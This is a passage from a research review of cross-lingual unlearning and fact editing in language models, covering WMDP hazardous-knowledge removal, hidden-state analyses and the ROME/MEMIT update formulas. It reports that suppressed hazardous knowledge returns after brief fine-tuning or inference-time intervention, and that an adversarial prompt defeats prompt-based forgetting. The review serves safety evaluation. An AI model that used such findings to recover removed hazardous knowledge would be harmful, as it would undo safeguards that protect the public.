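Individual language pairs give the idea mixed support. Japanese and Korean have similar grammar, and unlearning with gradient difference in either one left only about a quarter of the access in the other. But unlearning in English worked just as well in Korean, which differs from English in grammar, family and script. The Korean result also complicates Xiang and colleagues' finding that a shared script helps, although the three languages written in Latin letters (English, French and Indonesian) do fit it.

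Lu and Koehn explained transfer mainly by the amount of training text in each language. Farashah and colleagues disagree. They rely on a chart that orders the languages by resources rather than on a statistical test, but their figures support them. When answers were unlearned in French with gradient difference, their average likelihood in the nine other languages was 0.53. The average was 0.54 after unlearning in Indonesian, 0.66 in Japanese and 0.68 in Arabic. Indonesian is two resource classes below the other three, yet unlearning spread about as well from Indonesian as from French, and better than from Japanese or Arabic.

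The same figures also cast doubt on the study's claim that unlearning is more stable in high-resource languages. The researchers measured stability by the rise in perplexity, or how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. Unlearning in English caused the smallest average rise (0.55) and unlearning in Farsi the largest (1.44). But if we average these rises within each of the three resource classes, from highest to lowest, we get 0.98, 1.02 and 0.98, so English may be a special case rather than part of a trend.

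### Stereotypes already in the model

For pretrained knowledge, Farashah and colleagues used SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes about people from 178 countries. They turned the stereotypes into multiple-choice questions. One question describes a person as wealthy and asks who the person is, with four nationalities or places of origin and "Unknown" as the options. The unlearning penalised the stereotyped answer and rewarded "Unknown". It also penalised the model for drifting from its original predictions on general questions, to keep its other answers from changing.

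In this test, the model chose fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages after unlearning in English, and the results with NPO were similar. Unlearning in other languages often spread too, by varying amounts. Japanese answers shifted towards "Unknown" almost regardless of the unlearning language. The model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary Japanese text, and this damage could explain some of the shift.

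It's tempting to conclude that pretrained knowledge is more widely shared between languages than invented facts are, and so easier to unlearn in all of them at once. Farashah and colleagues attribute the spread to shared representations. But the two experiments differ in other ways that could produce the same contrast:

- The author experiment made many different answers less likely, while the stereotype experiment taught the model to give one answer to every question. A model could learn the habit of choosing "Unknown" in English and apply it in Hindi while keeping the stereotype. The researchers saw this habit spread within the experiment, because without the drift penalty the model also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions.
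- The author experiment measured the likelihood of full sentences in the target language. In the stereotype experiment, the model only had to choose from options that were already in front of it.
- The author experiment trained for five passes through the data, and the stereotype experiment for one pass at a quarter of the learning rate.

The original model was also more biased in some languages than in others, which the researchers say makes it difficult to judge how far the unlearning had spread. I think the results are good evidence that a trained preference for "Unknown" can cross languages, but they provide little evidence about whether facts from pretraining do. A better comparison would use the same kind of question, answer and training for both real and invented facts.

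### Real people from Wikipedia

Liu and colleagues came closer to such a test. They chose 100 real but little-known people, such as the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, whose English Wikipedia pages had fewer than 2,000 views a month. They kept only people about whom Llama-2-7B-chat could already answer at least four questions correctly in English. They made the model forget two people at a time, then repeated the questions in Spanish and French.

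The table gives results for five of the eight methods tested. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean better forgetting. Each score combines how little the response's wording overlaps with the correct answer and whether GPT-4 judged that the response revealed that answer.

| Method | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 88 | 87 | 81 |
| NPO | 80 | 81 | 79 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 76 | 76 | 70 |
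| Liu and colleagues' refinement of it | 86 | 84 | 87 |
| Instruction in the prompt to act as if ignorant | 83 | 90 | 85 |

No method lost more than about 7 points in either language, and Liu and colleagues conclude that most of them generalise. However, they don't report the original model's scores in Spanish or French, so some of the apparent forgetting may be on questions the original model couldn't answer either. They also mention translating the questions but not the answers. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct French answer would often share few words with the reference and look partly forgotten, although GPT-4 should have identified it as correct. Each score also comes from only about 50 questions, so small differences mean little.

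The prompt in the last row of the table removes nothing from the weights, yet it achieved the highest score of any method in Spanish. Its score fell to 5 when the researchers used an adversarial prompt in English. A model can therefore score high in Spanish or French and still have all the knowledge.

### Harry Potter in Spanish and Russian

The earliest of these tests used the Llama-2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had made to forget Harry Potter. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, reviewed 17 earlier studies of unlearning and related techniques and found that none had run tests in another language. They translated Eldan and Russinovich's test prompts into Spanish and Russian. The model continues a passage about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 judges whether the continuation contains details from the books that weren't in the prompt. The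 familiarity score is roughly the share of continuations that contain such details.

In English, the unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original. Both models did much worse in Spanish and Russian, but the unlearned one still scored below the original. Lynch and colleagues took this as a sign of meaningful transfer, but acknowledged that Llama-2's weakness in these languages limited what they could test.

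Several of the same researchers later published figures for Spanish in Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The original model's familiarity was 0.53 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Unlearning with the Who's Harry Potter method reduced it to 0.04 in both, a fall of 92% in English and 94% in Spanish, so transfer looks complete. Oddly, the original model scored higher in Spanish than in English, whereas Lynch and colleagues found that it did much worse in Spanish. The prompts or the grading may have changed between the two studies.

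Familiarity also particularly favors this unlearning method, because the method trains the model to avoid words specific to the books and the score depends largely on those words. When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions in English instead, the unlearned model did about as well as the original, and slightly better on questions with short answers. The model still had much of the knowledge in English, so the low Spanish score can't show that it had lost that knowledge in Spanish. Perhaps only the avoidance of certain words transferred, which would be easier for names like "Hogwarts" that are spelled the same in both languages.

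### Why these tests look more encouraging

The unlearning method probably isn't the main reason transfer looks better here than in most tests on invented facts. Liu and colleagues tested eight very different methods, and all did about as well in Spanish and French as in English.

The choice of languages matters more. Spanish and French are close to English, and in Aya, gradient difference in English also removed most knowledge of the invented authors in French. Results could be quite different for languages such as Hindi or Arabic, which neither Liu and colleagues nor the Harry Potter studies tested.

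The source of the knowledge may also matter. Llama-2's training text was mostly English, so much of its knowledge of Wattenbach in French probably transferred from English, whereas Aya learned about its invented authors directly in French. This difference could explain why NPO worked equally well in English and French on Llama-2 but left 67% of the French access in Aya. The difference in scoring is at least as plausible an explanation, since Liu and colleagues' score gives credit for answers the model never learned, and residual access doesn't.

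### Hazardous knowledge

Safety researchers are most concerned about knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced the standard test of whether a model has unlearned such knowledge, a set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Much of this knowledge is already in the pretraining data, so researchers can try to remove it from an ordinary model without first training the model on it.

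Sheshadri and colleagues tested RMU, which came from the same project, on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using documents on biology and cybersecurity as the forget set. Before unlearning, the model answered 62.5% of the biology questions and 43.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. RMU reduced its cybersecurity score to 28.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on a set of general exam questions fell by a fairly small amount, from 39.5% to 35.8%. Papers on more recent methods report similar success, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) describes accuracy close to chance.

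Models with these scores may still have the knowledge, even in English. After a very small amount of further training, the RMU model's scores rose to 50% in biology and 35% in cybersecurity. Across the standard methods that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, such training recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy on average. During unlearning, they also trained models to withstand deliberate disturbances to their internal states. This lowered the RMU model's cybersecurity score to 24.4% and made the knowledge harder to recover, but further training still recovered 60% of the lost accuracy on average.

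Chance accuracy is also only a rough substitute for the score of a retain-only model. A model that had never seen the hazardous documents could still answer some questions using ordinary biology, or rule out implausible options, so it would probably score above 25%. Nobody knows how far above.

A limited search of research papers found no study that unlearned WMDP knowledge in English and then tested the model in another language. The search didn't cover developers' safety reports, which may include such tests. For now, the claim that hazardous knowledge survives in other languages rests mainly on proxies and on analogy with harmless facts.

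The closest evidence on the method comes from Skow and colleagues, who found that RMU transferred poorly between languages in tests that used invented authors. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) is probably the closest in subject matter. It uses chemistry exam questions as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge, but first teaches them to the model by fine-tuning.

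English unlearning could transfer to other languages better or worse than the analogy suggests. If a model learned most of its technical biology from English papers, then most of what it knows in other languages would have come from English, and the experiments on planted facts suggest that English unlearning would work fairly well. But RMU trains the model to scramble its internal states on English text, and a question in Hindi might produce internal states different enough that the scrambling doesn't affect them.

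Translating WMDP would be an obvious next step, but a small model might score so close to chance in Hindi that unlearning could barely lower its score. Even in English, Zephyr-7B scored only 18 points above chance on cybersecurity before unlearning.

A multiple-choice test could also miss the most likely kind of leak, because the model only picks an option. The test would show whether unlearning affects questions in Hindi, but not whether the model can still explain the answer in Hindi. In tests on invented authors, RMU leaked most when both the question and the answer changed language.

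## What changes inside the model after unlearning in one language

A model that no longer names the genre Al-Kuwaiti wrote in may have lost the fact or may only have stopped stating it, and its answers can look the same either way. To tell the two apart, Xiang and colleagues looked inside the models they had used to measure how unlearning transfers between languages. They conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge instead of removing it. Some of their evidence is strong, but their layer-by-layer measurements support this conclusion less well than they first appear to.

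### How to compare hidden states

Xiang and colleagues compared hidden states, the vectors that a model passes from layer to layer. They used the state of the last token in the prompt, from which the model produces the first word of its answer, and compared pairs of states by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}.$$

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers calculated it for each layer and averaged over the questions in the forget set. They made two kinds of comparison:

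- The same question in two languages, in one model. A high value suggests that the model represents the question similarly in both.
- The same question in one language, in the model before and after unlearning. A high value suggests that unlearning changed little at that layer.

These cosine similarities must be compared with a baseline, because hidden states in such models all tend to point in roughly similar directions. Similarity was still high when the researchers paired unrelated questions, so they rely on how the values change from layer to layer and from model to model. Even a similarity of 0.98 can reflect a real difference, since two vectors of equal length would then be a fifth of that length apart.

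### Where the states diverge

In the Qwen model that had learned about the authors in English, an English question and its translation had similar states in most layers, but the states separated sharply in the last layers, where the model produces output in a particular language. After unlearning in English, the similarity between languages was almost unchanged in the early and middle layers and differed only in the late ones.

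Comparing the model's states for the same question before and after unlearning gave a similar result. The states hardly changed direction in the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged. Xiang and colleagues take this to mean that unlearning leaves the shared concept space largely intact and acts on the stage that turns meanings into words.

Their other measurements show that the early layers changed too. For most languages, unlearning moved the average state of the forget-set questions by about the same distance in every layer. So the early layers changed in much the same way for every question, and only the changes specific to individual questions grew towards the last layers.

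Chinese didn't fit the pattern. Its average state moved much further in the intermediate layers, roughly 8 to 18, than in earlier layers. In a two-dimensional plot, the Chinese states from before and after unlearning were clearly separated by layer 10. Of the five languages tested, Chinese therefore gives the weakest support for the claim that unlearning spares the middle layers.

Unlearning left the model's states about as far from those of the original base model, which was never trained on data about the authors, as they had been after fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues had also expected successful unlearning to bring the states back close to the base model's, and they see this result as a sign that the knowledge was suppressed or reorganised.

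But unlearning was meant to remove only two authors and preserve the other 198, so the unlearned model should be compared with a retain-only model, trained on just those 198. That training probably changes how a model processes every question of this type, so a retain-only model would presumably be far from the base model too. Without hidden states from such a model, the distance from the base model can't show that anything about the two unlearned authors survives.

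### Questions in one language, answers in another

A model that answers badly in German may be unable to find the fact, or may find it but fail to express it in German. Xiang and colleagues tested this with cross-lingual prompting, asking a question in one language and telling the model to answer in the language in which it had learned the fact.

The Qwen model taught in English scored 11 on German questions when it answered in German and about 72 when told to answer in English, a gain of 61 points. It scored 93 on English questions. The table shows the gain in points for each pair of languages.

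| Learned and answered in | English question | Chinese question | German question | Russian question | Turkish question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 29 | 61 | 30 | 27 |
| Chinese | 11 | – | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| German | 33 | 22 | – | 5 | 18 |
| Russian | 20 | 8 | 15 | – | 7 |
| Turkish | 33 | 11 | 22 | 17 | – |

The instruction also made the late drop in similarity between languages much smaller. Together, these results are good evidence that much of the difficulty is in producing the answer. The model can evidently use a German question to find something it learned in English.

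The researchers taught the model English sentences, and it can repeat them when told to answer in English. The model may be retrieving a memorised sentence that it can't translate, rather than a fact stored independently of any language.

Larger gains tend to go with stronger transfer of unlearning, but the relationship is loose. Across the 20 language pairs, the correlation is 0.50 and the rank correlation is 0.60. The largest gain in the table is for German questions to the English-taught model, yet unlearning in German lowered that model's English score by only 17 points. The pairs aren't independent, because they come from only five fine-tuned models. Without the Chinese-taught model, where gains and transfer were both low, the correlation falls to 0.40, which could be chance with 16 pairs.

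Xiang and colleagues explain the correlation by suggesting that unlearning in one language disrupts representations that another language also uses. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that unlearning leaves the shared space largely intact. Both could be right if unlearning attaches a new response to an unchanged internal state. For example, the late layers might learn to begin a refusal whenever the middle layers represent a question about Al-Kuwaiti. A question in any language that produces the same state would then trigger the refusal, even though the stored fact was unchanged.

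The prompting results can't confirm this, because Xiang and colleagues measured the gains before unlearning. The gains show what the languages shared at that point, but don't tell us what survived unlearning. When Shao and colleagues changed the answer language after unlearning, they recovered nothing on average. A refusal that begins before the model has settled on a language would fit that result better than blocked output in one language.

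### How multilingual models recall facts

Studies of recall without unlearning help show what each layer contributes. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied three multilingual models using facts the models already recalled correctly. XGLM and EuroLLM are decoder-only models, like Qwen and Gemma, while mT5 has a separate encoder that reads the input.

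Their main technique was to copy the state of the last token from an English prompt into the same layer of another prompt, then see how the answer changed. The result depends on what the copied state contains at that layer:

- They copied the state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The official language of France is". In the middle layers, this tended to make the decoder-only models answer with the capital, in Spanish. The state already specified that the question was about a capital, but not yet the language of the answer.
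- They copied the state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is". At somewhat later layers, the models often gave Germany's capital, in English. The state now specified both the capital and the language, but it didn't yet contain "Paris".
- In the last layers, the copied state contained the answer itself, and the models gave "Paris" whatever country the second prompt was about.

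XGLM and EuroLLM first identify the relation being queried, then the language to answer in, and only then retrieve the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language are identified at about the same time. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the representations of the subject and the relation are largely independent of language, while answer retrieval is language-specific. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes a similar process, in which an English-centred mechanism recalls the fact and late layers convert the answer into the target language.

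This supports the three-stage picture with evidence from real facts, which the translation and copying tasks of Wendler and colleagues couldn't provide. The evidence is also causal, because changing the state changed the answer. But the tests favoured languages the models knew well. Fierro and colleagues had to exclude Japanese, Hebrew and Persian from the analysis of both decoder-only models because the models answered too few questions correctly.

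The results also do not establish whether a model stores each fact only once. The request for a capital can transfer from English to Spanish, but the model still builds its representation of Germany from the Spanish text. It could add "Berlin" to that representation from a separate Spanish copy of the fact.

### Matching answers from separate copies

If a model names the same birthplace for Alan Turing in English and in Russian, it's natural to assume that both answers come from one stored fact. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, tested this assumption with about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and a range of models with 7 billion parameters. They compared two measures. Consistency is the share of facts known in one language that the model also knows in another:

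$$C(l_1, l_2) = \frac{|K_{l_1} \cap K_{l_2}|}{|K_{l_1}|},$$

where $K_l$ is the set of facts the model answers correctly in language $l$. To measure sharing, they edited 500 known facts in each language to make the model give a false answer. Sharing is then the proportion of successful edits in $l_1$ that also produce the false answer in $l_2$.

In every model, facts were more often consistent across languages than shared between them. In BLOOM, the most multilingual of the models, consistency between languages with different scripts averaged 36%, but sharing averaged only 8.4%. The gap could be much smaller between languages with the same script, where Mistral averaged 55% for consistency and 38% for sharing.

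Answer consistency and edit transfer sometimes gave opposite results. Answers in Cyrillic-script languages were more consistent with those in Latin-script languages than with one another, but edits transferred better among the Cyrillic-script languages. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence that languages share stored knowledge.

One reason may be that the facts a model knows in a low-resource language tend to be famous. It would probably know them in most languages even if it had learned them separately in each language.

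The sharing measure can miss a shared fact if the editing method writes to a layer other than the one that stores it, as Verma and colleagues caution. The test also required an exact match with the new answer, which is harder across scripts. The 8.4% for BLOOM therefore probably underestimates how much its languages share. Three editing methods gave strongly correlated results (0.87), so the pattern doesn't depend on the details of any one of them, although all three mainly change the middle layers.

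The Qwen model that learned about the authors in English, Chinese and Russian kept most of its Russian score after English unlearning. Unlearning may have suppressed a shared fact only at the English output stage, or the model may have stored a separate Russian copy. A surviving answer in a language the model was taught in directly is therefore weak evidence that the English version is still there.

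### Does a late change mean that the knowledge survives?

The argument that unlearning suppresses a fact rather than erasing it assumes that the middle layers hold the fact in a form that languages share. Unlearning barely changes the states there and mainly changes the later layers, which turn the fact into words, so the fact must still be in the model. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* similarly argues that changing deep layers can't erase knowledge that earlier layers still encode.

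The argument depends on whether the states that Xiang and colleagues compared, which came from the last token of the prompt, would contain the fact. In the decoder-only models that Fierro and colleagues studied, that token's state in the middle layers represented the type of information requested, and the answer appeared only in later layers. If Qwen works the same way, its middle-layer state for a question about Al-Kuwaiti's genre mostly represents a request for a genre. That state could be almost the same in a model with no information about him.

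Unlearning could have erased the fact early on, where the model processes the tokens of Al-Kuwaiti's name. The loss would still show up at the last token only in the later layers, because that is where information about him reaches it. The observed pattern therefore fits both removal and suppression.

We would also expect the training to cause the late divergence whether or not it erased the fact. DPO taught the model to refuse, so the state that produces the first word of its answer has to change. A more informative test would compare the states at the author's name and include a retain-only model to show what those states look like when the fact is absent.

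Similarity also doesn't establish retrieval, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge, because two hidden states can point in nearly the same direction without the model using the same fact in both cases. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) tested models on multiple-choice reasoning questions in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*. The hidden states of larger models were more likely to leave the shared representation than those of smaller ones, yet the larger models were better at retrieving knowledge across languages. Steering a model's hidden states towards the shared space still improved its performance, so similarity seems to have some bearing on retrieval.

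Recovery is much better evidence than similarity. Xiang and colleagues report that an intervention at inference time restored about half of the lost performance in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma, which suggests that unlearning suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it. If the facts were gone from the weights, the models should have done little better than guess, even with the intervention.

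Some of the restored score could come from guessing, because a model that stops refusing will sometimes give a plausible answer. Applying the same intervention to a retain-only model would show how much guessing contributes. Guessing is unlikely to account for most of a 90% recovery, but it makes the Qwen figure harder to interpret. The half of Qwen's score that didn't return may reflect knowledge that is gone, or knowledge that the intervention failed to reach.

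Suppression would be unsurprising after DPO, which trains the model to refuse. But the same intervention also recovered a substantial part of what Gemma had lost after gradient ascent and NPO, neither of which trains refusal.

An earlier paper, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), reached a similar conclusion without comparing languages. It separated the information stored in a model's MLPs from the coefficients that determine how strongly the model uses each piece. When the researchers restored the original coefficients and attention states, the recovery score peaked above 0.9 in both models they tested, where 1 is full recovery. They concluded that unlearning by fine-tuning mainly changes how a model retrieves knowledge, especially in the deep layers. However, the restored values may have contained part of the answer, since they came from the original model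 processing the same text.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that brief further training restored about three-quarters of the lost accuracy on hazardous knowledge, which also suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than erased. Suppression is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the forgetting that these fine-tuning methods produce. Whether the surviving knowledge sits in a space that all languages share is less certain. The intervention worked to some extent in all five languages, which suggests that unlearning has a similar effect whatever the language of the question, but the model could still store separate copies of the fact for different languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence for a shared space. It reports that removing a component shared between languages made a fact disappear in all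 of them.

These conclusions may not extend to larger models or larger requests. Xiang and colleagues studied two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and report the layer-by-layer comparisons for Qwen. If larger models leave the shared space more often, as Lim and colleagues found, the same measurements might give quite different results for them.

The forget sets were also very small. A model can probably learn to refuse 40 questions with small adjustments near the output, but forgetting thousands of documents might require deeper changes. Xiang and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple facts and small forget sets.

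## Why an edit computed in one language misses another

Unlearning changes a model through training, so researchers have to work out afterwards what changed inside it. Locate-then-edit methods instead calculate the change with a formula, which also gives the exact effect of an English edit on a Hindi question at the edited layer. Verma and colleagues use this to separate two possible faults. Too little of the change may reach the other language, or the part that does may point in the wrong direction.

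### The ROME update

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) derive the formula for ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a key–value store that maps a key $k$ to a value $Wk$. They assume that training has fitted $W$ to a large set of keys and values, the columns of $K$ and $V$, so that $WK$ is as close to $V$ as possible.

To change the author of *Lolita* in English, ROME needs one new pair:

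- The key $k_1$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of "*Lolita*". Meng and colleagues average it over 50 short random openings, so that it doesn't depend on one context.
- The value $v_1$ is the vector that the search for "Shakespeare" finds. The search includes a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "*Lolita* is a".

Before the edit, the layer's output for this key is $Wk_1$. The edit therefore has to add the residual $r_1 = v_1 - Wk_1$.

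Many changes to $W$ would add $r_1$ at this key. ROME picks the new matrix $\hat W$ that disturbs the existing memory least:

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_1 = v_1.$$

The original matrix already minimises the error without the constraint, so it satisfies $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The constraint adds a term with an unknown vector $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier), giving $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_1^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C = KK^\top$ and $\Delta W = \hat W - W$, leaves

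$$\Delta W\, C = \Lambda k_1^\top, \quad \text{so} \quad \Delta W = \Lambda k_1^\top C^{-1}.$$

The change must add exactly $r_1$ at the key $k_1$, which fixes $\Lambda$. The result is

$$\Delta W = r_1\,\frac{k_1^\top C^{-1}}{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_1}.$$

This is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix. The row vector reduces any key to a single number, and the layer adds that number times $r_1$. A ROME edit can therefore add different amounts of $r_1$ for different questions, but nothing else.

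### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit alter

MEMIT stacks the keys and residuals of a whole batch of edits into matrices $K_1$ and $R_1$. It gives up the strict constraint and minimises the total error on new and old facts together:

$$\Delta W = R_1 K_1^\top (C + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) describes a method that spreads an edit over several layers. The method finds the target vector at the last of these layers, then has each layer contribute a roughly equal share of the change.

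AlphaEdit uses a projection matrix $P$ to confine the edit to little-used key directions. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, estimate those directions from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. For a first batch of edits, their solution is

$$\Delta W = R_1 K_1^\top P\,(K_1 K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}.$$

Verma and colleagues use a slightly different version of AlphaEdit, which calculates the MEMIT update first and then multiplies it by the projection, so their results may not exactly match those of the original method. The main argument still holds, because $R_1$ is on the left in both versions, and anything the edit adds is therefore a mixture of the English residuals in the batch.

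### How much of the edit arrives

Let $k_2$ be the key for the Hindi question about *Lolita*. After an English ROME edit, the layer's output for that key is

$$\hat W k_2 = W k_2 + \alpha\, r_1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_1}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is 1 for the English key itself and 0 for a key the edit doesn't affect. It differs from an ordinary similarity measure because $C^{-1}$ discounts the directions that many stored keys use. In an invented two-dimensional example, $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the English key is $(1,1)$ and the other language's key is $(1,0)$, they are only 45 degrees apart, but $\alpha$ is about 0.01 because they overlap only in the first direction, which $C^{-1}$ scales down by a factor of 100.

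For ROME at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, Verma and colleagues report average values of 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. German reaches about 0.4 near layer 12, while Hindi and Urdu stay below 0.08 at every layer.

Verma and colleagues link this order to grammar. Chinese usually puts the verb between subject and object, as English does, while Hindi and Urdu put it last. But ROME calculates a key from the subject's name and some random text before it, so the word order of the question can't affect the key directly. Spelling is a simpler explanation for German, since many names are spelled the same in German and English, but it doesn't explain why Chinese comes ahead of Hindi.

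When many facts are edited at once, the edits also interfere with each other. $\alpha$ becomes a matrix that records how strongly each English edit affects each question in the other language. The diagonal entries measure the effect of each edit on its own question, and the rest measure interference. For MEMIT, the interference was 4 to 5 times the size of the diagonal in German and 8 to 20 times in Hindi and Urdu. A batch of 50 facts has 49 times as many off-diagonal entries as diagonal ones, and the size of each group is the square root of its summed squares, so a ratio of 7 would mean that a typical unrelated edit affects a question as strongly as the right one. The Hindi and Urdu ratios are above 7, so a typical unrelated edit affects a question in those languages more than the right edit does.

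### What a direct edit would have added

An edit made directly in Hindi would find its own value $v_2$ and add the residual $r_2 = v_2 - Wk_2$. The English edit adds $\alpha r_1$ instead, so it misses by $r_2 - \alpha r_1$. To see where the miss comes from, split $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^\perp, \qquad \gamma = \frac{r_2 \cdot r_1}{\|r_1\|^2}.$$

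By Pythagoras, the squared gap relative to the size of $r_1$ is

$$\frac{\|r_2 - \alpha r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}.$$

The first term vanishes if the edit arrives with the right strength, $\alpha = \gamma$. No value of $\alpha$ changes the second.

For English to German at layer 20, the averages are $\alpha = 0.212$, $\gamma = 0.470$ and 0.913 for the orthogonal part $\|r_2^\perp\|/\|r_1\|$. The squared gap is then $0.258^2 + 0.913^2 \approx 0.07 + 0.83 = 0.90$, and the gap is about 0.95. This figure is illustrative, not measured, because each fact has its own three numbers, but it does show that the orthogonal part accounts for nearly all of the miss. In the other three languages, that part averages between 0.88 and 0.97.

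Two residuals can be related even when a large part of one is orthogonal to the other. The same averages imply a cosine of about 0.46 between the English and German residuals and 0.22 between the English and Urdu ones. Two random vectors of the same dimension (4,096) would typically have a cosine below 0.02.

### Whether English data could supply the missing part

If $r_1$ predicted $r_2$, engineers could correct an English edit for Hindi without optimising in Hindi. Verma and colleagues trained a linear regression, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour method to predict $r_2$ from $r_1$ on some facts, then tested them on others. At layer 20, the best predictor explained 3.6% of the variance of $r_2$ in German, 2.8% in Chinese, 1.2% in Hindi and 0.8% in Urdu.

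These percentages are much lower than the cosines would suggest, possibly because residuals for all facts share some general direction. The researchers score the predictors against the average residual, so predicting a direction common to every edit does not improve the score. English and Hindi residuals may therefore share very little that is specific to the particular fact.

Verma and colleagues also prove a limit. For any correction $f$ that uses only the English residual,

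$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r_2 - \alpha f(r_1)\|^2 \;\ge\; \eta \,\text{Var}(r_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the share of the variance of $r_2$ that $r_1$ and $\alpha$ leave unexplained. The inequality is certain, but the size of $\eta$ is an estimate, and a better predictor might lower it. The limit also doesn't apply to a correction that reads the Hindi question, or even one that knows the target language is Hindi. In practice, someone who can translate the question can usually translate "Shakespeare" too, and can then make the edit in Hindi.

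The mismatch could also come from a bad choice of layer to edit. To test this, Verma and colleagues took 82 facts, measured the orthogonal part at seven layers from 4 to 28, and kept the lowest value for each fact and language. The average fell from 0.86 to 0.77 in German, from 0.90 to 0.80 in Hindi, from 0.87 to 0.78 in Urdu and from 0.93 to 0.80 in Chinese. They report that these falls are highly significant, but a fall was almost guaranteed, because the seven layers included layer 20, the one originally used. The more useful result is that most of the mismatch remains even with the best layer for each fact and language, which no one could identify from English data alone. The best layer also varied widely between facts. For Hindi, the most common choice was best for only 27 of the 82.

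### Training the languages to line up

Verma and colleagues then tried to close the gap before editing, by training the model to represent the same fact similarly in different languages. They fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 with a contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(h_1^{(i)}, h_2^{(i)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(\text{sim}(h_1^{(i)}, h_2^{(j)})/\tau\big)}.$$

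Here $h_1^{(i)}$ and $h_2^{(i)}$ are the internal states at the last token of the subject for fact $i$ in two languages, and sim is cosine similarity. $B$ is the number of facts in a training batch, and $\tau$ (set to 0.07) controls how sharply the loss separates facts. The loss is low when each fact is closer to its own translation than to the other facts. A second loss, next-word prediction on Wikipedia text, was meant to preserve the model's general ability. The training facts came from ZsRE and the test edits from CounterFact.

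The table gives averages before and after this training for English ROME edits at layer 20. The gap column applies the formula above to these averages, so it is again only an illustration. Efficacy is again the percentage of cases in which the new answer beats the old one.

| Language | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | Orthogonal part | Gap | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.470 → 0.486 | 0.913 → 0.861 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 73 → 61 |
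| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.231 → 0.261 | 0.901 → 0.952 | 0.92 → 1.02 | 50 → 50 |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.197 → 0.223 | 0.882 → 0.941 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 47 → 59 |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.297 → 0.302 | 0.966 → 0.960 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 34 → 40 |

Far more of the English edit now reaches every language, but the gap hardly shrinks in German and grows in the other three. This is partly because $\alpha$ overshoots. A German edit would use about half of $r_1$, but the English edit now delivers 86% of it.

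Efficacy rose in Urdu and Chinese, stayed flat in Hindi and fell in German. It also rose in English, from 51% to 64%, so some of the gains in Urdu and Chinese may come from the model being easier to edit in general. Results for other combinations of method and model were just as mixed. AlphaEdit lost 6 or 7 points in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese on the same model, and ROME got worse in 14 of 15 settings on Gemma-3-4B.

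The log-odds shifts are more informative than efficacy here. After the alignment training, an English ROME edit shifted the odds towards the new answer by 1.45 in English (up from 0.24) and 1.18 in German (up from 0.38). The shift was still zero in Hindi, and it was 0.06 in Urdu and −0.15 in Chinese. About 60% of the English change now reaches the Hindi question, but it doesn't make the new Hindi answer more likely. This is probably the study's best evidence that the direction of the change matters as well as its strength. The English residual may mostly push the model towards the English spelling of the new answer, which would also help in German.

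The training lowered accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 4 to 8 points in every language. Guessing among the test's three labels scores about 33%, so the fall in Urdu from 45% to 37% removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. Longer training did much more damage. In Gemma, perplexity on Urdu text rose from about 15 to nearly 300 by the fifth pass through the data.

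### Chinese edits and English edits

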